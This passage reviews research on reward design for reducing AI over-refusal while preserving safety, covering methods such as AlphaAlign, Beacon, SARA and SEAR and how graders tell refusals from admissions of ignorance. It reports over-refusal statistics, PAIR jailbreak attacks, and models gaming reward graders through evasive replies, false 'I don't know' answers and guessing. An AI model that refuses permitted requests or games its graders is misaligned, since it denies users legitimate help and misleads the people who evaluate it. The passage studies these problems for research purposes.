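The safety score rewards any inoffensive text, including text that ignores the question. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about Molotov cocktails by saying that cocktails are sweet. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising, responses became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests.

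Using the preference model to score responses to both harmful and harmless prompts produced nearly the same trade-off between safety and compliance as separate rewards did, but over a narrower range. Separate rewards therefore gave developers more settings to choose from, including safer ones, but there was little evidence that they increased compliance at any given level of safety.

Adding ambiguous but harmless prompts from OR-Bench had a clearer benefit. It reduced refusals on XSTest without reducing safety when at least half of the training prompts were harmful.

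Training on a larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. With an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it resisted about 94% of attacks by PAIR, a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get the target model to comply. Some of TARS's low over-refusal comes from the imitation stage, which had already reduced refusals substantially before the reward was applied. Reinforcement learning then made the model safer but somewhat less helpful.

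### Refusals a program can check

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes unwarranted refusal directly. A refusal gains a fixed number of points on a harmful prompt and loses the same number on a harmless one, while complying scores 0 on both. A program detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A small separate reward for following the required format does not affect the choice between refusing and complying.

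A second component rewards the quality of answers to harmless prompts. A reward model scores the responses in each group, and any non-refusal that scores above the group's average gets a bonus equal to its distance from the average in standard deviations. Answers below the average get no bonus or penalty.

Without the bonus, the refusal threshold is 0.5. If a refusal is worth 1 point and the bonus averages 0.4, which is roughly what bell-shaped scores would give, the threshold rises to 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58. AlphaAlign uses PPO instead of GRPO, so normalization within each group does not cancel these amounts.

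The researchers trained on about 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset, and XSTest. They measured over-refusal on harmless prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset that tests whether models decline the right prompts. The table shows results before and after training.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, WildGuardTest | Successful PAIR attacks | Harmless prompts refused, CoCoNot |
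|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 11.1% → 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 3.7% → 6.9% |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say that AlphaAlign breaks the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The two smaller models improved on both, but over-refusal nearly doubled on the 7B model. Circuit Breaker, an alternative method that interrupts the internal activity behind harmful output, led to less over-refusal than AlphaAlign on two of the three models.

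The safety results may also somewhat overstate the model's safety, because the evaluation first applied the same kind of phrase matching as the training reward. Both could count a response as a refusal if it apologizes and then gives harmful instructions.

Removing the helpfulness bonus weakened the model's general abilities, but the researchers did not report how this affected over-refusal. In another experiment, they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B without the bonus, and the model's over-refusal rate kept falling. The direct penalty for refusing harmless prompts may therefore be enough to control over-refusal, and the bonus may mainly protect the quality of the answers.

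### Limiting the reward for safe but useless replies

A refusal can get a high safety score even if it helps nobody. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this with Beacon, a method introduced in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. A reward model rates each response for safety, utility and honesty. For harmful prompts, the reward depends only on the safety score. For harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores.

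The invented scores below are for responses to the earlier question about killing a Linux process.

| Response | Safety | Utility | Honesty | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, recognized as safe | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Direct answer, marked down for the word "kill" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If safety were the only criterion, the refusal would earn as much as the best answer. Taking the minimum lowers its reward to 0.63, which is still higher than the reward for a good answer that the reward model wrongly scores as risky. The design therefore works only if the reward model doesn't mistake alarming words for actual risk, which is the same error the training is supposed to correct.

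Beacon also adds a KL anchor that applies only to harmless prompts, on top of GRPO's usual one. This lets training change responses to harmful requests while keeping responses to harmless ones close to the starting model's. The anchor suits a model that rarely over-refused to begin with. If a model already refused a third of harmless requests, the anchor would tend to preserve those refusals.

The rest of the method makes the model more cautious, so these two parts have to offset that. Because GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group is unsafe, Beacon also trains the model to imitate a safe reference response to each harmful prompt. It also drops the responses with the weakest signal from each group. The table shows Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rates on XSTest.

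| Version | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 2.0% |
| Beacon without the separate rewards or the extra anchor | 14.4% |
| Beacon without the separate rewards | 7.8% |
| Beacon without the extra anchor | 6.6% |
| Full Beacon | 1.2% |

Both parts help, but most of the over-refusal they remove came from Beacon's own safety training. The full method over-refuses only slightly less than ordinary GRPO but is much safer. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the harmful response rate was 38.4% before training, 30.1% with ordinary GRPO and 2.0% with Beacon.

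Beacon's advantage over ordinary GRPO was larger on an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary GRPO raised that model's over-refusal rate from 0.4% to 25.6%, while Beacon left it at 0.4%.

The ablation is less informative about safety. Elsewhere in the study, the average safety error covers four tests, including over-refusal on XSTest. Under that definition, the version with 14.4% over-refusal could not have its reported average of 2.36%, because over-refusal alone would contribute 3.6 points.

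### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Reasoning models can discuss harmful methods at length before refusing. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) therefore base half of the harmful-prompt reward on the reasoning. Their method, SARA, gives a higher reward when the reasoning is safe and identifies the harm early. On harmless prompts, another model rates how strongly the answer refuses, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reward falls from 1 to 0 as that rating rises. Because the rating measures only refusal, a made-up answer can receive the same reward as a correct one.

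The SARA study trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones from FalseReject, a collection written to provoke unwarranted refusals. The 8B model's helpfulness score on the hard part of OR-Bench rose from 67.6 to 91.2, and its share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 79.8% to 95.4%. The 14B model's helpfulness score fell slightly, from 97.8 to 96.8, while its share of safe answers rose from 64.0% to 95.0%. The study did not test SARA without the harmless-prompt reward.

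Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *SAVeR²*. On harmless prompts, which also came from FalseReject, their grader rewards reasoning that recognizes the request as harmless, an answer consistent with that reasoning, and correct, useful content. The table shows results for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged over three over-refusal tests and two safety tests.

| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
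|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SAVeR² without harmless-prompt training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless-prompt training | 22.3% | 96.1% |

This result is the clearest evidence that rewarding answers to harmless prompts reduces over-refusal. The reward prevented about 25 unwarranted refusals per 100 harmless prompts but led to about three more unsafe responses per 100 harmful ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, that trade is worthwhile unless an unsafe response is more than about 8.6 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal. The trained model still refuses almost five times as many harmless prompts as the starting model did.

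The safety scores in the study's main comparison match those of the 7B version trained without harmless prompts, so the best safety scores and the lower over-refusal come from different models.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) presents SEAR, a method that uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, SEAR rewards the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a cap of 0.3, and the final answer for being safe. GRPO calculates separate advantages for the two parts. On harmless prompts, the reward averages a general helpfulness score and a language model's judgement of whether the response refuses. The idea is that considering a harmful interpretation can help a model recognize when a request has a harmless one.

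The experiment started from the TARS model after its imitation stage and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Combining the competing rewards into one score for the whole response made the reasoning steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts less helpful. Scoring the parts of the response separately prevented this.

SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and complying with harmless requests, compared with 0.892 for rewarding only the final answer and 0.909 for a 7B TARS model. The combined score is the square root of the average of the two squared rates, which favours models that do well on one rate and poorly on the other. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, whereas a harmonic mean would give it 0. SEAR's gain may be real, but the combined score does not show how much of it came from fewer unwarranted refusals.

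### Why the results cannot be ranked

Four of the methods have separate over-refusal rates from before and after training. They use different starting models and mostly different tests.

| Method and model | Harmless training prompts | Over-refusal test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaAlign, Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly and the safe part of XSTest | CoCoNot | 3.7% → 6.9% |
| Beacon, Qwen3-8B | Harmless part of an existing safety dataset | XSTest | 0.4% → 1.2% |
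| SARA, distilled 8B | FalseReject | OR-Bench, hard part | 32.5% → 8.8% (100 minus helpfulness) |
| SAVeR², distilled 7B | FalseReject | XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject | 4.7% → 22.3% |

Results on the same test may not be comparable across papers. The Beacon and SAVeR² studies both used STAR-1, a supervised safety method, as a baseline on the same distilled 7B model. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 2.4% in Beacon and 30% in SAVeR². Differences in training, prompt selection or grading could explain the gap, which is larger than most of the improvements the papers report.

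Sun and colleagues applied TARS and AlphaAlign to the same distilled 7B model, and neither method was safer on both benchmarks. TARS gave more safe responses to the plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT (91.1% against 86.6%), while AlphaAlign did better on WildJailbreak (95.2% against 78.0%). Sun and colleagues did not compare the two on over-refusal.

Refusal rates on harmless prompts depend heavily on how ambiguous the prompts are. After training on harmless prompts from FalseReject, SAVeR² refused 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, 18% in OKTest and 39% even in FalseReject. A low rate on XSTest alone, such as Beacon's 1.2%, may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles harder prompts.

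Like rule-based rewards, all these schemes depend on accurate prompt labels, but some tolerate errors better than others. If someone mislabels the Linux question as harmful, AlphaAlign rewards the model for refusing it. TARS would give the full reward for either a refusal or a normal answer, as long as the moderation model found nothing harmful in the text. Because TARS scores the response, it limits the damage from a wrong label, much as safe completions do. Labelling a harmful request as harmless is more dangerous under either method, because both then reward the model for helping.

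### Which harmless prompts to train on

Harmful training prompts also contain ordinary words, and a model can learn to refuse other prompts that contain them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such wording "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. One of their examples is a request for help making a fake testimonial video with paid actors. A model trained to refuse this request can also learn to associate refusal with phrases such as "create a video" and "can you help me".

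To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt while keeping the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. They also wrote three increasingly distant paraphrases of each rewritten prompt.

An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts before safety training. After supervised training on refusals alone, it refused all of them and 96.4% of the most distant paraphrases. When training also included ordinary harmless prompts with a weight of 80%, it refused 71.4% of the closest versions and 45.4% of the most distant. In a related experiment, the harmless questions that Llama 2 refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal activity than the ones it answered.

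Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples. One contained about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the other contained 248 examples built from the triggers. The table averages refusals over five harmless test sets and successful harmful requests over three others.

| Harmless training examples | Llama 3: harmless refused / harmful fulfilled | Qwen2.5: harmless refused / harmful fulfilled |
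|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 6.5% / 83.4% | 3.9% / 85.5% |
| 22,000 general instructions | 89.6% / 0.5% | 67.5% / 0.3% |
| 248 matched prompts | 28.5% / 4.4% | 28.5% / 3.2% |

Llama 3 refused 95.8% of the math problems in GSM8K with general instructions, but 1.0% with the matched prompts. Over-refusal still remained far above its starting level, especially on the hard part of OR-Bench, where Llama 3 refused 59.2% of the prompts.

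The refusal threshold helps explain why matching matters. If a phrase appears only in harmful training prompts, the probability of harm given that phrase is 1 in the training data. The threshold is below 1 for any finite penalty k, so refusing prompts with that phrase always has a higher expected reward than complying. The model never loses k for these refusals because no harmless prompt contains the phrase. Adding even a few harmless prompts that contain it lowers the probability of harm, and the model then loses k when it refuses them.

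These results come from supervised training, and the effect may be larger or smaller when a model learns from its own sampled responses. Still, TARS's gain from ambiguous prompts is consistent with these results. Developers using separate rewards should therefore pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their topic, verbs and phrasing, instead of adding more general instructions.

The pairs need careful checking. Xue and colleagues accepted a rewritten prompt if GPT-4o answered it, so the training set reflects GPT-4o's judgment of which requests are acceptable. The rewritten filing-cabinet request also includes "legally and securely". If many rewrites contain such assurances, a model could learn to comply whenever a user adds one, even when the request is harmful.

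## How graders tell a safety refusal from an admission of ignorance

Rewards for factual accuracy and rewards for safety treat declining to answer differently. TruthRL gives "I don't know" a neutral score, while AlphaAlign deducts points for refusing a harmless request. A developer who wants to use both kinds of reward in one model needs a grader that can tell whether the model declined and why. The wording often doesn't make the reason clear, because a refusal like "I can't help with that" and an admission of ignorance like "I can't find any record of who wrote it" both start with "I can't."

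### Ways to detect declining

If a user asks who wrote an obscure novel, the model might hedge ("It may be by Edith Hale, but I'm not sure"), answer partially ("I can't say who wrote it, but it came out in the 1920s") or change the subject ("Novels of that period have many admirers").

The simplest grader searches for fixed phrases. A search for "I can't" would count a partial answer containing that phrase as declining, and would count a reply that changes the subject as an answer. Phrase searches also depend on how a particular model words its replies. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B opened nearly all its admissions of ignorance with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", which a search for "I don't know" could easily miss.

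The rest of the reply often shows why the model declined to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes inducing refusals by strengthening patterns in a model's internal activity. Patterns taken from incomplete requests made the model briefly express confusion, while those taken from harmful requests made it mention danger, illegality or morality.

If the model must abstain in a required format, a program can detect abstention reliably without interpreting the wording. Abstain-R1, by Liang and colleagues, has the model write "I don't know" in a box reserved for the final answer. But the program reads only the box, so a hedged answer with "Edith Hale" in the box counts as a confident one. The format instruction can also change how often the model abstains. *Dr. No* (2026) reports the effect of telling models to reply with exactly "unanswerable" when an image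 did not contain the answer to a question. On one test set, the models recognized many more unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed.

When the model must signal its choice with a designated first token, as in Che and colleagues' experiments, it has to decide whether to answer before it writes any reasoning, and it cannot give a partial answer.

Refusal classifiers are models trained to label a response as a refusal or an answer. They handle unfamiliar wording better than a phrase list, but they can miss evasive replies. Language-model judges are the most flexible, since their instructions can specify how to treat hedged and partial answers, but those instructions must also distinguish safety refusals from admissions of ignorance. Itai and colleagues' judge recorded only whether the model had declined, so it would have counted a safety refusal of a question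 about a fictional novel as abstention.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests the two behaviours separately, using a language-model judge for unanswerable questions and a safety classifier or exact matching for harmful requests. This works for evaluation, where the researcher knows which test a prompt belongs to, but it does not detect when a model gives the wrong reason for declining.

### What each grader makes profitable

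The table applies three graders to the four kinds of prompt. As in TruthRL, correct answers earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Complying with the harmful request also earns −1. The first grader counts every kind of declining as abstention and scores it 0. The second treats every "I can't" as a refusal, which earns +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. The third scores refusals the same way but gives 0 to admissions of ignorance and requests for clarification.

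| Prompt | Response | All declining is abstention | Every "I can't" is refusal | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | "Jane Austen" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| | "I can't help with that" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| | A wrong name | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Who wrote this obscure novel? | "I can't say, because I don't know" | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| | "I can't help with that" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| | An invented name | −1 | −1 | −1 |
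| When did *Casino Royale* come out? | "I can't tell which film you mean" | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| | One date, as if there were only one film | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. | "I can't help with that" | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| | "I can't, because I don't know how locks work" (untrue) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| | The tutorial | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the first grader, refusing a harmless factual question scores higher than answering it incorrectly. A model with a 40% chance of being right averages −0.2 by answering and gets 0 by refusing. An honest "I don't know" also scores 0, so the model gains nothing by giving the true reason for not answering.

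The second grader encourages the model to make up answers. If the model has a 10% chance of naming the obscure novelist, guessing earns −0.8 on average and admitting ignorance earns −1, so the model scores better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. AlphaAlign's phrase list creates a similar problem because it includes "I cannot", which can also appear in an admission of ignorance.

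Recording why the model didn't answer removes both errors. On the obscure novel, admitting ignorance now earns 0, guessing averages −0.8 and refusing earns −1. The scheme still works if the grader makes some mistakes. If the grader mistakes 20% of honest admissions for refusals, admitting ignorance averages −0.2 and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

However, a model inclined to refuse a harmless question could falsely say "I don't know" and earn 0 instead of −1. The grader could catch this by checking, as KARL does, whether any of the model's other sampled responses were correct.

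### Larger graders and less over-refusal

Mu and colleagues used hand-labelled responses to test how accurately graders of four sizes judged the yes-or-no statements behind their rule-based rewards. They had also used those responses to refine the graders' instructions, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too high. The table's last two rows show how often the combined reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one.

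| Measure | Smallest | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over all statements | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy on "states an inability to comply" | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on "complies at least partly" | 63.4% | 34.5% | 76.8% | 90.4% |
| Ranking errors, harmless prompts | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Ranking errors, prompts calling for a hard refusal | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

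The smallest grader did worse than chance overall. The two smallest graders' scores for detecting statements of inability to comply add up to 100%, as they would if one grader always answered yes and the other always answered no. The small grader's 94.4% may therefore reflect no skill.

When Mu and colleagues trained the same medium-sized model with each grader, larger graders led to less over-refusal, while safety stayed about the same. This may be because even the weakest grader usually ranked the ideal refusal highest on harmful prompts, but made far more ranking errors on harmless ones, where the model needed a clear signal to answer.

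None of the 21 statements covers ignorance. The closest is an unambiguous statement of inability to comply, so a grader could easily count "I can't tell you who wrote that" as a refusal.

A grader that misjudges correct answers can also cause abstention. Wei and colleagues retrained TruthRL with a rule-based grader in place of a language model. On CRAG, this model got almost nothing right and about 4% wrong, so it abstained on about 96% of the questions. The version trained with the language-model grader abstained on 24%.

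The rules probably rejected correct answers whose wording differed from the reference. If a grader accepts only a fraction m of correct answers, a model that is right with probability q gets an average reward of 2qm − 1 for answering. When m is below one half, even a model that is always right gets a higher average reward by abstaining.

The choice among capable judges mattered much less. When Wei and colleagues had three large models score the same trained model, its error rate ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%.

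### What models wrote when refusal cost points

A model can also learn to decline in ways the grader doesn't recognize. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used GRPO to make Qwen2.5 models stop revealing facts about ten famous people, a task called unlearning. Ideally, a model asked about Bruce Lee's fighting style would say something useful about martial arts without mentioning Lee.

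They compared four rewards. The simplest gives 1 if the response contains none of a list of forbidden terms and 0 otherwise. Another adds a penalty for refusing, using a refusal classifier from garak, a toolkit for security tests. If N is the classifier's probability that the response is not a refusal, a response without forbidden terms earns

$$0.4 + 0.6N$$

An explicit refusal earns about 0.4, and an evasive reply that the classifier accepts as an answer earns about 1. A useful answer that contains a forbidden term earns 0. The third reward gives refusals 0 and has a language model score everything else for usefulness and leakage. The fourth uses the same classifier but rewards refusals.

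A separate judge then labelled responses to new questions. The table gives the median percentages across the ten people, for models that were first trained to imitate examples of the desired behaviour. A response can have more than one label.

| Reward | 1.5B model: declined or avoided / useful on broader topic / leaked facts | 7B model: same measures |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden terms | 99 / 2 / 1 | 18 / 96 / 50 |
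| No forbidden terms, refusals penalized | 38 / 98 / 31 | 46 / 98 / 37 |
| Language-model judge, refusals score 0 | 61 / 99 / 3 | 78 / 98 / 2 |
| Refusals rewarded | 100 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 9 / 7 |

Penalizing refusal made the 1.5B model much more useful but also made it leak far more. The 7B model declined or avoided the topic more often with the penalty than without it, but results varied so widely between people that the difference may be due to chance.

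Some models exploited the classifier's errors. When asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Karl Marx, a 1.5B model trained with the refusal penalty but without the imitation stage apologized, cited the laws and guidelines it had to follow, and offered help with other topics. The classifier labeled this an answer. A 7B model rewarded for refusing responded to a question about Marlon Brando's acting technique with only "This method is transformative," which the classifier labeled a refusal.

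The study cannot show whether the penalty also suppressed honest admissions of ignorance, because the judge's refusal label also covers admissions of ignorance and topic avoidance. Including avoidance also explains how, under the third reward, 78% of answers could be labeled "declined or avoided" while 98% were labeled useful. For example, an answer that discusses martial arts instead of Bruce Lee can receive both labels.

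### Who decides that a refusal is unwarranted

Even a grader that reads every response correctly needs a standard for when the model should have helped. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines requests for help breaking rules that arguably do not deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule changed retroactively. Over-refusal tests built from harmless prompts do not cover these requests, because they do involve rule-breaking.

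One study tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 generated cases, including a control group with fair rules. The models declined 75.4% of the requests to evade unfair or illegitimate rules. They declined 59.6% of such requests even when helping required no independently dangerous knowledge. These figures include "deflections", in which a model offers sympathy or legal alternatives but not the help requested.

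Simply penalizing these refusals could make a model too permissive. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to break indefensible rules, the highest rate in the study, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to break fair ones, compared with an average of 4.2%.

Pattison and colleagues used a language model to keep only cases where a politically moderate observer would immediately see the injustice, and two people reviewed a sample. A developer could reasonably adopt a stricter policy, since a real user may misdescribe the rule and the model usually cannot check. A grader trained on the paper's standard would penalize refusals that the stricter policy requires.

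The study also shows that a model's reasons are harder to grade than its decisions. Pattison and colleagues compared their language-model judge with each of two human reviewers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 and 0.93 for whether a response helped, refused or deflected. It was only 0.59 and 0.51 for whether the model had considered the case against the rule, and 0.56 and 0.50 for whether it had cited an independent harm. A reward that depends on the reason for declining may therefore be much noisier than one based only on the decision.

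### Does training one kind of declining change the other?

Penalizing a model for refusing safe requests could make it less willing to admit ignorance, and rewarding it for abstaining could make it refuse more requests as unsafe. No published study appears to have tested either effect directly with reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from supervised training and from experiments that alter a model's internal activity.

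In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to decline both unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge. When safety training came first, the models refused unsafe requests reliably but gave substantially fewer correct answers to factual questions. Reversing the order preserved their accuracy. The two kinds of training therefore interact, but changing only their order does not show the effect of each one alone.

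They also wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matching topics. Each set had an unsafe request, a harmless version of it, a question beyond the model's knowledge and an answerable version of that question. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate unsafe from harmless prompts also separated unknown from answerable questions with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unknown and answerable questions separated unsafe from harmless prompts with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This suggests that changing safety refusal may affect abstention more than changing abstention affects safety refusal.

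Estimates differ widely on how similar a model's internal patterns are when it refuses for safety and when it admits ignorance. Son and colleagues found a similarity of 0.70–0.79, while Itai and colleagues found 0.19, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The studies used different models and prompts, and Son and colleagues reported the similarity at the layer where it was highest.

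Suppressing one kind of declining does not necessarily eliminate the other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing the safety pattern nearly eliminated over-refusal, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. But Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce excessive abstention could weaken safety.

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* measures how much refusal weakens as a model becomes more truthful. The researchers shifted the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from a pattern associated with false answers. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but the success rate of harmful requests on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 27.9%. A smaller shift raised the success rate of harmful requests to only 2.2% and accuracy to only 15.6%. Reward training might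 avoid this trade-off if it included harmful prompts, because the model would lose points for complying with them.
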